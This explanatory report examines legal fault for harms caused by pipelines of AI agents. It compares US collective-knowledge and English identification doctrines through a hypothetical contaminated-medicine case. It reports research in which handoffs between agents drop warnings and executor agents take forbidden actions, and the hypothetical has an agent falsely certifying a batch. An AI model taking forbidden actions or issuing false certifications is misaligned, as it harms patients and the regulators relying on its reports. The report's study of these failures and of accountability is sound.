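# Legal fault for harms caused by chains of AI agents

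## How a chain of AI agents works and what the law means by fault

Businesses increasingly give work to AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with little human involvement. Several agents often work in sequence, and different companies may supply them. When such a chain injures someone, the victim or a prosecutor usually has to show that a person or company was at fault, meaning that they intended the harm, knew of the danger, took an unjustified risk or were careless. This can be hard because the facts that would have warned a person may be scattered across several agents' records, and perhaps nobody read them all. Courts faced a similar difficulty long before AI, in large companies where each employee knew only some of the facts. Some jurisdictions responded by combining what the employees knew, others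 by judging the company on its systems. Lawyers now have to ask whether these approaches extend to AI agents and to the businesses that supply and use them.

### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

The term "AI agent" has no generally accepted definition. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority drew up with a working group from the legal community, identifies the features that matter for liability. An agent works with little or no human intervention between the instruction and the outcome. It breaks a goal into steps and changes the steps when they fail. A language model does the planning, and the agent acts through tools, usually ordinary code that searches the web, queries a database or places an order. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish "goal autonomy",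 which the human user keeps, from "solution autonomy", which the user gives to the agent. A business can therefore have little idea of what its agent did, even when it knows exactly what it asked for.

A pipeline is a chain of AI agents in which each passes its output to the next. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes data or instructions to another, often as a written summary or plan. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes two ways of building such systems. Developers give each agent a specialised role, or they connect separate agents on a software platform, sometimes with an "orchestrator" agent that assigns the tasks. Most companies that sell agents get the underlying model from another company, so even a short pipeline can contain the work of several firms.

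A later agent in a chain often sees only what the earlier one wrote. *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of handoffs in fields that include scheduling and care coordination, describes how one agent's summary becomes the next agent's "ground truth". If the summary leaves out a restriction, the next agent cannot tell that one applied. Correct findings can also be lost this way. In the diagnostic system that *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines, a result disappears if the agent that computes it does not pass it to whatever writes the final verdict. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues that attributes a large share of failures in multi-agent systems to information that is lost or misread between agents.

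Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In each of 1,296 trials, a first AI reviewer with access to the full file correctly identified a reason to stop, such as a missing approval. A second step wrote a handoff, and a third, the executor, chose an action without access to the full file. When the handoff carried the warning unchanged, the executor never took the forbidden action. When the handoff had been compressed repeatedly, 97.2% of the warnings were weakened or missing, and the executor took the forbidden action in 31.9% of trials. Handoffs that treated the problem as someone else's responsibility weakened fewer warnings (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%). Often the warning was still present in some form, but as a formality to complete later.

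The researchers then took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and restored the full warning. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero, so the failure lay in the handoff, not in the executor's ability to obey a warning. Telling the executor to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, but it left the handoffs as damaged as before, so a business that looks only at final outcomes could miss the problem for a long time. Because the tasks were synthetic and the executor was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative, the percentages are a poor guide to how often real pipelines fail. The experiment does show that a pipeline can lose a warning that one of its agents had correctly identified.

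*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses an idea from management theory called the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. An AI agent's zone is wide because the agent complies with any request that does not trigger a safety rule. In a longer chain, a small misunderstanding can therefore pass through more agents without any of them questioning it.

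### Who stands behind an agent

The Singapore working group sorted the people and companies around an agent into seven kinds.

| Actor | What it does | What it mainly controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provides the language model that plans and selects tools | Training data, model design, safety tests and built-in limits |
| Tooling provider | Provides the tools that an agent can call | The tool's code, security and access rules |
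| Platform provider | Provides a platform on which others build agents | Terms of use, security, the models and applications on offer |
| System provider | Builds the agent | The agent's standing instructions, order of steps, choice of tools, approval features |
| Deployer | Uses agents for its own business purposes | Permissions, use policies, human oversight |
| End user | Uses the agent, at work or privately | Instructions, monitoring, approvals, reliance on the output |
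| Third party | Feels the effects of someone else's agent | Very little |

Model developers, tooling providers, platform providers and system providers are all vendors, meaning companies that supply a model, an agent or a tool. The deployer is the operator, the business that runs the pipeline for its own purposes. One company can have several roles, as when a business builds and uses its own agents. The paper's annex adds two actors that matter especially for pipelines. One supplies the orchestration layer, the software that routes work between steps. The other configures and runs that software day to day, sometimes for clients. Either may have shaped a faulty handoff between steps.

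The companies in this chain that know about a risk may not be the ones that can control it. A model developer knows the weaknesses of its model but not what its customers' customers will do with it, while the business at the far end knows the job but may never hear of the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete picture, and give three reasons why that business may be unaware of a risk: a supplier may know of the risk but keep it confidential, the supplier may not know of it either, or the risk may come from the interaction of parts made by different suppliers and appear only once the system is in use. These differences matter to a lawyer looking for fault, because somebody knew about a risk that was kept confidential, but it's possible that nobody knew about one that arises only from the interaction.

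### The kinds of fault

Fault covers intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The Criminal Code of the Commonwealth of Australia (2024) defines all four. The Model Penal Code, a template for American legislatures, has a very similar list. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks the terms on that list from most to least culpable: purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently.

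A worker in charge of a refrigerator full of vaccines acts with intention if he unplugs it to spoil them. He acts with knowledge if he ships a box aware that the vaccines in it have spoiled, whatever he hopes will happen. He is reckless if he sees the temperature alarm flashing, realises there is a substantial risk that the vaccines are warm, and ships them anyway with no good justification. He is negligent if he never looks at the alarm and a reasonable person in his place would have.

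Under the Australian definition of negligence, which is a criminal one, the worker must fall so far short of reasonable care, and create so high a risk, that he deserves criminal punishment. In a civil claim for compensation, ordinary carelessness is enough if the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and the carelessness caused the loss.

Intention, knowledge and recklessness all require that somebody was aware of something. Negligence does not, because it compares what a person did with what a reasonable person would have done, and someone can be negligent for failing to find out about a danger. Scattered information is therefore a much greater obstacle to claims that require awareness than to negligence claims. If ten people each have one harmless-looking piece of information about a danger, it is far from obvious that any of them knew of the danger, but it may be quite clear that someone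 should have put the pieces together.

Strict liability requires none of the four kinds of fault. The seller of a kettle that explodes because of a defect may have to pay even if the seller took every reasonable care. People easily confuse strict liability with negligence because neither requires awareness. *5.1 Fault elements*, the Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide for legal practitioners, classes negligence as a kind of fault and strict liability as liability without fault. Under strict liability in Australian criminal law, a defendant still has a defence if he considered the facts and made a reasonable mistake about them, but absolute liability removes that defence too.

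### Whose fault it can be

A company has no mind of its own, so courts use a rule called attribution to decide whose acts and state of mind count as the company's. For example, if a managing director knows that a product is dangerous, a court may treat the company as knowing it.

Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong that another person committed, most often an employer for an employee. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the employer pays, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Gabison and Xian, writing mainly about American law, contrast this with the employer's own wrongs, such as hiring someone without proper checks or failing to supervise them. They also note that a business is not vicariously liable in this way for an independent contractor, which matters when a separate company runs one of the agents.

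An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a complete wrong. Suppose that a wrong requires knowledge, and that five employees each know one fact that is innocent on its own. None of them has committed the wrong, so the employer is not vicariously liable. The law can combine the five facts only through attribution, by treating the company as knowing all five even though no individual did.

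AI agents cannot be sued, owe a duty or commit an offence, because they are not legal persons. As the law stands, any fault for what a pipeline does must therefore belong to a human being or a company. The Singapore paper starts from the premise that agents are not legal persons, and so does English law. The law firm HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports the same premise in a draft statement issued in January 2026 by the taskforce, an expert body on law and technology. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the final statement of July 2026 adds that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system as such, although an employer may be liable for an employee who uses one carelessly. Gabison and Xian, by contrast, suggest that negligence, possibly with vicarious liability, may suit agents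 as they grow more autonomous. Their analogy is awkward because they accept that present agents cannot give the consent on which a legal agency relationship rests.

### The medicine batch

In a hypothetical case, a medicine distributor uses three AI agents. Agent 1 reads notices from suppliers and records that batch 114 of a medicine is contaminated. Agent 2 summarizes the records but omits the notice. Agent 3 reads the summary and certifies to the medicines regulator and to a hospital that batch 114 has no open notice. The hospital gives the medicine to a patient, and the contamination injures her. The chain fails at agent 2, which makes a kind of error that Sun and colleagues produced repeatedly in their trials.

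The legal position depends on who ran the agents and what any human being saw, so the case comes in four versions.

1. The distributor runs all three agents. The record of the contamination sits on its own systems, and no human being has read it.

2. Vendor X runs agent 1 and vendor Y runs agent 2. The distributor runs only agent 3 and cannot see the vendors' records. X holds the warning, Y made the omission, and the distributor issued the certificate.

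3. The distributor runs all three agents, as in version 1, but one of its employees saw an alert and ignored it.

4. Batch 114 is not contaminated, there is no notice to drop, and the certificate is true. Here the agents also deal with shortages. Agent 1 replaces a medicine that is out of stock with batch 114 of an approved equivalent, and agent 2 replaces the liquid used to dilute it with another approved liquid. Each substitution is safe alone. Together they injure the patient. Every agent met its specification, and no record anywhere states the danger.

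Engineers know the pattern in Version 4 well, though it may look contrived. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) defines it generally as components that each passed their own checks interacting to produce unsafe behaviour in the whole system. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that agents which are safe on their own can be unsafe as a group. They also prove that no general method can predict whether an agent will run a dangerous program, and that the problem remains intractable even with limits on the agent's memory and running time. These results concern agents in general and do not rule out checking whether two particular substances are safe together, which a pharmacist might have done in a minute.

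The possible claims require different kinds of fault. A prosecution for the false certificate requires knowledge. In the United States, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which the data service TRAC reproduces, punishes false statements to the federal government only if the person makes them "knowingly and willfully". Potts Lawyers' *False or misleading information* quotes the Australian equivalent, which applies to a person who gives information knowing that it is false or misleading, or that it omits something without which it is misleading. In versions 1 to 3 the certificate is certainly false, but the prosecutor still has to find a person or company that knew it was false.

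The patient's own negligence claim requires proof of carelessness. She must show that the distributor or a vendor owed her a duty of care and did less than a reasonable business would have done to prevent this kind of harm. She does not have to prove that anyone knew about batch 114.

A claim for a defective product does not require fault. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. This is easy enough to claim about a contaminated medicine, but to claim it about one of the agents, she must first persuade a court that software is a product. Gabison and Xian point out that software has some characteristics of goods and some of a professional service.

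## How United States law adds up employees' knowledge

The New York Central railroad was the first company to test these questions in the Supreme Court, in a case simpler than those involving scattered knowledge. In 1904 it carried sugar from New York to Detroit at a published rate that was usually 23 cents per hundred pounds. Its traffic managers agreed by letter that a Detroit sugar dealer would pay only 18 cents, because the dealer might otherwise have shipped by water, and the railroad refunded the difference. Federal law made such rebates a crime, and under the Elkins Act of 1903, whatever an employee did within the scope of his job also counted as the railroad's own act. A jury convicted the railroad, which was fined $108,000, and its assistant traffic manager, who was fined $6,000.

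The company appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court and lost in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). It had argued that fining a company punishes innocent shareholders and that no board of directors can authorise a crime. The justices replied that companies already paid damages for their employees' wrongs, and that criminal liability went "only a step farther". They added that the government could not effectively enforce the law against rebates if only individuals faced punishment while the railroads kept the benefit. A company could therefore be held responsible for the "knowledge and purposes" of the people it had given authority.

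Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) write in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that the rule now requires at least one employee to have committed the whole crime, including its mental element, while acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The railroad's managers easily met these conditions, since they knew the published rate and agreed to undercut it.

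The same article, by lawyers at Covington & Burling, describes a case in which no single employee knows all the relevant facts. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows of a conflict but does not know about the certificate. The certificate is false, but neither employee has knowingly lied, so there may be no crime for which the company can be held liable.

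The collective knowledge doctrine avoids this difficulty by treating a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know within the scope of their work. Federal courts were already using the idea against trucking companies in the 1950s. The leading case involves a bank.

### The Bank of New England

Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough made thirty-one cash withdrawals from one branch of the Bank of New England. On each visit he gave a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and the teller gave him a single sum of more than $10,000. Treasury regulations required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within fifteen days. The bank reported none of McDonough's withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. Failing to report was a felony if it was wilful and part of a pattern involving more than $100,000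 in a year.

The jury convicted the bank on thirty-one counts. It acquitted McDonough, and it acquitted the branch's two head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, of helping the bank commit the offence. The First Circuit rejected the bank's appeal in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987).

According to the opinion, the customer went to one teller on each visit and received one lump sum, so nobody at the bank had to combine several tellers' memories to discover that more than $10,000 had gone out. Later writers have sometimes overstated how scattered the bank's knowledge was. In Connor Elliott's *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review Online, the customer uses a different teller for each transaction of just under $10,000, so that no teller sees the total.

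The jury may have had to add up what the staff knew about the law. The bank argued that the regulations did not clearly cover a withdrawal made with several small cheques. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew of its duty if any one employee, within the scope of the job, knew that multiple cheques required a report. Alternatively, she said, if "Employee A knows one facet of the currency reporting requirement", B knows another and C a third, "the bank knows them all".

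On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction invited a conviction for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". The First Circuit disagreed and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". It reasoned that large companies divide their operations into small parts, so a company's knowledge of an operation is the total of what is known in each part.

Besides knowledge, the prosecution had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, which the trial judge defined as having a specific intent to disobey the law. As with knowledge, she allowed two kinds of proof. The jurors could find that an employee had wilfully failed to do what was necessary to file a report, or that the bank as an institution had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. To decide whether the bank had shown such indifference, they were to consider how it informed its employees of the law,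 whether it checked on them, and how it carried out its stated policies. Neither kind of proof involves adding innocent facts together to establish a guilty intention.

The prosecution hardly needed to add up employees' knowledge to prove that the bank knew. Both head tellers knew how McDonough withdrew his money and knew the bank's filing rules. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable and had learned this from Murphy. An instruction to combine a customer's transactions also appeared in a May 1983 memo, in the branch manual and on the back of the report form.

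Wong also testified that Murphy once deliberately filed no report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected him of arranging his withdrawals to avoid reports. On 7 August 1984 the branch manager and a head teller learned from law enforcement officers that the withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had about a week to report the withdrawal of 31 July, but it filed nothing for another nine months.

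Nyquist and colleagues slightly overstate Murphy's role when they think that the court relied on her, rather than on employees' combined knowledge, and that the case is therefore an ordinary one of *respondeat superior*. The "good customer" testimony concerned one occasion, but the jury convicted the bank for thirty-one. The jury also acquitted Murphy, which is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with the idea that the bank was guilty because she was. When the First Circuit explained why the evidence was sufficient, it mentioned Murphy but ended by pointing to the indifference of employees who had so many suspicions and so much information, yet had not even asked whether the withdrawals were reportable.

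It is unclear from the verdict which kind of proof the jurors accepted. The court approved adding together employees' knowledge as a matter of law, though the evidence in this case made doing so largely unnecessary. The jury could not have convicted the bank on that combined knowledge alone, because it had to find wilfulness separately.

### Adding knowledge and adding intent

Collective intent is a disputed extension of collective knowledge that combines separate pieces of innocent knowledge into a guilty intention. In the example of employees A and B, the collective knowledge doctrine treats the company as knowing that it filed a certificate and knowing of the conflict that made it false. Under collective intent, a court would also conclude that the company lied. A person who knew both facts and signed anyway would almost certainly be lying, but the company may "know" both only because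 A knew one and B knew the other.

Courts have usually refused to extend this approach from knowledge to intent. In *First Equity Corp. v. Standard & Poor's Corp* (1988), investors sued for fraud over an alleged printed error, and a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the claim without a trial. In a passage that Nyquist and colleagues quote, he accepted that a company may have the collective knowledge of its employees but not a culpable state of mind "possessed by no single employee". They also quote *LBS Bank*, a 1990 Pennsylvania criminal case in which the judge added up employees' knowledge in the same way but wrote that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly".

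This division works well enough when an offence requires intention as well as knowledge. It is much less useful when a statute requires only knowledge, because adding up employees' knowledge then establishes the whole mental element. One such statute is the False Claims Act, which allows the government or a private whistleblower to recover triple damages and penalties from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the claimant does not have to prove intent to defraud.

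The Fourth Circuit's *US ex rel. Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Company* (2003) concerned a contractor that falsely certified it had no conflict of interest. One employee knew the facts that made the certificate false, but according to Crowell & Moring's *Fourth Circuit Interprets Corporate Knowledge And Materiality Under FCA* (2004), there was no evidence that this employee knew the company needed a certificate or had submitted one. According to the law firm Venable, the employee who submitted it knew nothing of the conflict. The court still held the company liable and upheld a penalty of $195,000, or $7,500 for each of 26 invoices, although nobody had proved actual loss.

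The same judges rejected "cobbling together" innocent pieces of knowledge. They would not combine two employees' partial knowledge of the conflict, but they did combine one employee's full knowledge of it with a certificate signed by another. This considerably extends a company's liability when one employee signs a statement that another knows to be false.

The D.C. Circuit (2010) examined the doctrine at greater length in a case against Science Applications International Corporation. The company advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the release and recycling of radioactive materials, and also worked for businesses with an interest in the subject. Its contracts required it to disclose such conflicts. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all the employees knew "into one collective pool of information". The jury found for the government and awarded almost $2 million. The judge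 tripled that amount and added $577,500 in penalties.

The D.C. Circuit set aside the False Claims Act judgment but left the breach of contract verdict in place. The trial judge's instruction allowed the jury to find the company liable even if no employee was aware, or recklessly unaware, of both the Commission's contract and the conflicting business, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The appeals court called this "negligence or mistake by another name", and Congress had written the Act to exclude honest mistakes.

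The government relied on *Bank of New England*, which the D.C. Circuit distinguished on two grounds. The first, that the bank's intent had depended on the wrongful intent of specific employees, overlooks the instruction on organisational indifference. The second is more persuasive. The First Circuit had adopted collective knowledge to stop companies from escaping liability by dividing up what their employees knew, and Congress had already dealt with that danger by including deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard in the Act. A contractor whose structure keeps it from learning that its claims are false can therefore be liable if the claimant proves that the structure amounted to either. The court also accepted that a jury could infer recklessness from the company's "systems and structure". It therefore rejected collective knowledge without fully returning to the requirement that a single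 employee be guilty.

The prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, seemed for a time to have established collective intent in criminal law. The company was charged with knowingly and wilfully violating the Pipeline Safety Act. A prosecutor told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could rely on the actions of all the company's employees together. The company asked the court to dismiss the indictment, arguing that no court had ever combined the intent of several employees. In December 2015 the judge refused, ruling that the grand jury could consider whether employees who knew of a legal duty and disregarded it had together shown the company's wilfulness.

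Nyquist and colleagues give good reasons to read this narrowly, although some commentators took it as an endorsement of collective intent. The judge stressed that nobody had invited the grand jurors to build an intention out of innocent facts, and he could have dismissed the indictment only for an error that prejudiced the company. The older cases he relied on also involved companies with a specific regulatory duty, a definition of wilfulness that included indifference, and facts that went beyond an innocent mistake. In July 2016 the trial jury was instead told that it could find the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had.

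Scholars disagree about how widely courts accept even the addition of knowledge. Elliott writes that most federal appeals courts have adopted the doctrine. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, writes that most of them still require that one employee have all the knowledge needed for a conviction. Diamantis is probably closer to actual practice, since Elliott also says that courts rarely apply the doctrine. Judges often approve of it in general terms, but convictions that depended on it are hard to find.

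### Three readings of the doctrine

On the plainest reading, a court adds together what all the employees learned at work and treats the company as knowing the total, whether or not the employees ever spoke to each other. The First Circuit's argument for this is that a company chooses how to divide its work and should not be able to avoid liability through that choice.

Simply adding up employees' knowledge can put innocent companies at fault. Elliott imagines a tax preparation firm where one employee submits a return without knowing that it contains false information. Another employee knows but is out sick that day. If their knowledge is added together, the firm knowingly submitted a false return.

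Diamantis uses an example to show the problem with adding up employees' knowledge. If someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have five dollars, you have all the information you need, but you don't know the answer until you add the amounts and get $4.94. Similarly, a company whose employees each hold one fact has information without knowledge if nobody puts those facts together. Treating that information as knowledge also gives the company a reason not to investigate, because an internal audit helps to prevent crimes but can also produce the knowledge that turns lawful conduct into a crime. However, a rule that always requires one fully informed employee rewards companies that spread information thinly among their employees.

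In a 1997 law review article, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein called the broad version "a frightening bedtime story" and proposed a narrower reading. They argued that the courts in *Bank of New England* and earlier cases assumed the company had been wilfully blind, meaning that it deliberately avoided confirming a fact it suspected. The trial judge's instructions in *Bank of New England* partly support this reading. She told the jurors that they could infer knowledge from conscious avoidance, and asked whether the bank as an organisation had "consciously avoided learning about" its duties.

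Elliott objects that wilful blindness makes no sense for a company treated as a single mind. Its employees already have the facts, so the company would have to know something and avoid knowing it at the same time. This is easier to answer than Elliott allows, because a manager can avoid hearing what a subordinate knows, and only the manager's avoidance matters. The practical side of the objection is harder to answer, because some businesses are so badly organised that crimes result even though no manager avoided learning anything in particular. A court that insists on wilful blindness must then either acquit or look for blindness in vague evidence about the company's culture.

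Elliott would ask instead whether the company built an adequate system for obeying the law. The idea comes from management cybernetics, the study of how large organisations regulate themselves, which the British academic Stafford Beer founded. Any system of control discards most of the information that reaches it. A thermostat, for example, reduces every temperature to "too hot" or "too cold". This is harmless if the discarded information is irrelevant, but a company that discards what the law requires it to notice has built its controls badly. On this reading, a court adds up the employees' knowledge to show that the company had the information it needed to comply, and then examines why its controls failed to use it.

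Where a regulation states what a company must report, the court can compare the company's practices, policies and resources with that duty. For a general crime such as fraud, it would have to consider industry practice, how often the same kind of offence went undetected, and how easily the company could have caught it. The tax preparer would escape liability if the employee's silence went against the firm's policies and its usual way of carrying them out. Diamantis reaches a similar position by different reasoning. He would ask how much it would have cost the company to bring the information together, and how similar companies would have handled it.

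This reading is weak because a badly built control system is usually a sign of carelessness, and punishing it under a statute that requires acting "knowingly" means convicting for negligence. The Bank of New England complained of exactly this, and the D.C. Circuit refused to allow it. Elliott's leading example doesn't support the reading either. In the essay, the bank's controls fail because they detect only single transactions above $10,000, but McDonough's withdrawals *were* single transactions above $10,000, and the bank had written instructions that covered them. Its staff ignored the rule, and the bank did little about it. The theory fits the jury instruction on flagrant indifference better than it fits the facts, because that instruction directed the jury to the bank's policies and how it carried them out.

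### The Justice Department's change of policy

Prosecutors decide which of these theories to bring to court, and the Justice Department has lately turned away from collective knowledge. On 9 June 2025 it issued guidelines for enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the statute against bribing foreign officials. It told prosecutors to concentrate on individuals who committed crimes and to "not attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". The next day Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Criminal Division, said in a speech that enforcement should focus on individual misconduct and not on "collective knowledge theories".

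Galeotti and the Deputy Attorney General, Todd Blanche, went further at a conference in December 2025. Nyquist and colleagues report that both said prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct they can attribute to the company. Galeotti acknowledged there may be exceptions.

This was the policy in March 2026. Its effect is uncertain because courts had already left so little room for collective intent. The policy does not bind judges, a later administration can reverse it, and the time limit for prosecuting some offences will run past the end of the present administration. Prosecutors can also argue that a company deliberately kept its employees apart, or that its own policies show a guilty state of mind. The Covington lawyers, whose firm advises companies, therefore warn them not to relax their compliance work.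 The policy concerns criminal cases, so a whistleblower can still try a collective knowledge argument under the False Claims Act, although the case law is an obstacle.

### The medicine batch with human clerks

Version 1 of the medicine case could have three human clerks, all employed by the distributor, in place of the AI agents. A records clerk reads the supplier's notice and writes down that batch 114 is contaminated. A summary clerk condenses the records and carelessly leaves the notice out. A certifying clerk, who sees only the summary, certifies to the regulator and the hospital that the batch has no open notice.

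Under *respondeat superior*, a prosecution of the distributor for making a false statement "knowingly and willfully" fails because the records clerk knew the truth but certified nothing, the certifying clerk believed the certificate, and the summary clerk was only careless. If the summary clerk had deliberately left out the notice to get the certificate issued and the batch sold, he might have committed the crime, and the distributor would then be liable for it.

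A court that follows *Bank of New England* can add the clerks' knowledge together, so that the distributor counts as knowing both that the batch is contaminated and what it has certified. The prosecutor still has to prove wilfulness, and one careless omission is not enough. Flagrant indifference might be enough if managers had heard for months that the summaries were leaving out notices and had done nothing, much as the bank did nothing after the officers' warning. But the First Circuit accepted indifference as wilfulness under a regulatory statute with a duty to report, and a court might not accept it for the crime of making false statements.

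The result also depends on which of the three readings the court adopts. If the offence required knowledge alone, simply adding up the employees' knowledge would be enough to convict the distributor. On Hagemann and Grinstein's reading, the distributor would be acquitted unless somebody had deliberately avoided learning about the notices. On Elliott's reading, the result would depend on the summary form. If the form had a space for open notices that the clerks normally filled in, the omission was an isolated slip, but without such a space, the distributor had built a system that was bound to lose the warning.

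The government could have a better chance with a civil claim. Suppose the hospital is federal, the distributor bills it for the medicine, and the hospital would not have paid without the certificate. If a court followed the approach in *Westinghouse*, the records clerk's knowledge would probably be enough under the False Claims Act, even if she had never heard of the certificate. The D.C. Circuit seems to require more. It looks for either an employee who knew, or recklessly failed to know, that the distributor was breaking a term that mattered to payment, or a system so poor that running it was reckless.

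In all these variations, the records clerk has read the notice, so at least one human knows that the batch is contaminated. In version 1 itself, an AI agent reads the notice and no human knows, so a court has to decide whether the agent's record counts as knowledge before adding anything up.

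## How English law looks for one senior person at fault

English courts have mostly refused to combine what different employees know. When an offence requires a guilty mind, they look for someone senior enough to count as the company and ask whether that person was guilty. Lawyers call this the identification doctrine and the senior person the company's "directing mind and will". A statute in force since June 2026 allows many more managers to count as the company, but the prosecutor still has to find one who committed the offence.

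### A packet of washing powder

The leading case began in September 1969, when a pensioner went to a Tesco supermarket in Northwich to buy Radiant washing powder. A poster in the window offered it for 2s. 11d., but he could find only packets at the normal 3s. 11d. A shop assistant had run out of reduced packets the evening before and put out ordinary ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement. Clement, who was supposed to check the special offers each day, wrote "All special offers O.K." in the record book without looking at the washing powder. The magistrates fined Tesco £25.

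In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), Tesco was charged with advertising a price lower than the real one, which was an offence even if nobody meant to mislead. Tesco had a defence if another person had caused the offence and Tesco itself had taken all reasonable precautions. It had trained its store manager, Clement, sent him written instructions, and placed a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director above him. The result depended on whether Clement's carelessness counted as Tesco's own. The House of Lords held that it did not, so Tesco won.

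Lord Reid said that a company has to act through living people, most of whom are only its servants. But when someone acts *as* the company, "his mind is the mind of the company". He included the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers in this group. He also included anyone to whom the board had delegated part of its management, with full discretion to act without instructions. Clement had some 60 people under him, but he took orders from above, and Tesco had several hundred managers like him.

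The prosecution had warned the Lords that the more remote a shop's owner was, the harder it would be to convict him. Six weeks after the decision, an MP, Mr Fletcher-Cooke, similarly complained in the Commons that nobody had expected a large company to escape by blaming one of its managers (Hansard, 1971). The minister saw no need to change the law. The complaint has more force for offences that require knowledge, because the owner of a single shop often knows what happens there and the directors of a large chain rarely do. In practice, according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the doctrine applied only to board members, and even then prosecutors could find it hard to prove their case.

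### Choosing the person by the purpose of the rule

The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from New Zealand, loosened the doctrine in a case about a secret share purchase. In 1990 a group tried to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company and pay for it with the company's own money. They needed temporary finance. Koo, the chief investment officer of a Hong Kong firm called Meridian, and a colleague supplied it from funds that Meridian managed. This gave Meridian a large shareholding, and New Zealand law required Meridian to disclose the holding once it knew about it. Meridian disclosed nothing, and its board and managing director did not know about the purchase.

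The New Zealand Court of Appeal held Meridian responsible because Koo was its directing mind and will. The Privy Council, in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), reached the same result without deciding whether he was. Lord Hoffmann said that a court should normally apply the company's constitution and the ordinary rules of agency. If those would defeat the purpose of a statute meant to apply to companies, the court must work out whose knowledge was meant to count as the company's. Here it was the knowledge of whoever had bought the shares with the company's authority. Otherwise, a company could avoid disclosure by keeping its board uninformed.

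A person's function can therefore matter more than his rank. If a statute required medicine distributors to report batches they knew were contaminated, a court might treat the knowledge of whoever handled suppliers' notices as the company's, however junior that person was. But in *Meridian*, Koo himself knew all the relevant facts. The decision allows a court to choose a different person only in exceptional cases, and it provides no basis for combining the knowledge of two people who each know half the facts.

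### Two innocent minds

The English authority on divided knowledge concerns the sale of a bungalow. A married couple bought it for £2,400 after an estate agent, Skinner, told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks soon appeared, and the couple's new home turned out to have subsided four times before. The seller, Strain, knew facts that made Skinner's statement untrue, but did not know that Skinner was making it. The couple sued for deceit. Their lawyers argued that a seller and his agent are one person in law, so Strain's knowledge and Skinner's statement together amounted to fraud.

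The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, had written about this problem as a barrister. He distinguished a "fraudulent division", in which the seller deliberately keeps his agent ignorant so that the agent will mislead the buyer, from an "innocent division", in which nobody plans the deception. A seller is liable for a fraudulent division. Devlin had some reservations about Strain's honesty, but he found that this division was innocent and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal agreed in *Armstrong and Another v. Strain and Others* (1952).

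Devlin wrote that "you may add knowledge to knowledge", but that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one. American judges later drew much the same line between collective knowledge and collective intent. Devlin's reason, in a passage of *Armstrong v Strain*, was that "know" has two senses. A man knows a fact in the first sense if he was once told it and has "pigeon-holed it somewhere in his brain". He knows it in the second only when he is fully conscious of it, and deceit requires this second kind of knowledge. An unread supplier's notice in a database is, at best, knowledge of the first kind.

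Lord Justice Singleton also cautioned that if a company officer writes something untrue while many of his colleagues know the truth, a court may well find that he did not believe it himself or did not care whether it was true. The court would then be using the colleagues' knowledge as evidence of the writer's own state of mind.

Judges have applied the rule to companies ever since, most recently in a dispute over the sale of a pharmaceutical business. The seller, Johnson Matthey, promised the buyer that it was not renegotiating any important contract on worse terms. The promise was false, because the business's largest customer for one ingredient had received a rival offer of about $8 a gram, half the price it was paying, and the business would have to match it. But the contract allowed this claim only if the buyer proved fraud or wilful misconduct. The buyer argued that it was enough if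 any one of four executives knew the facts that made the promise false.

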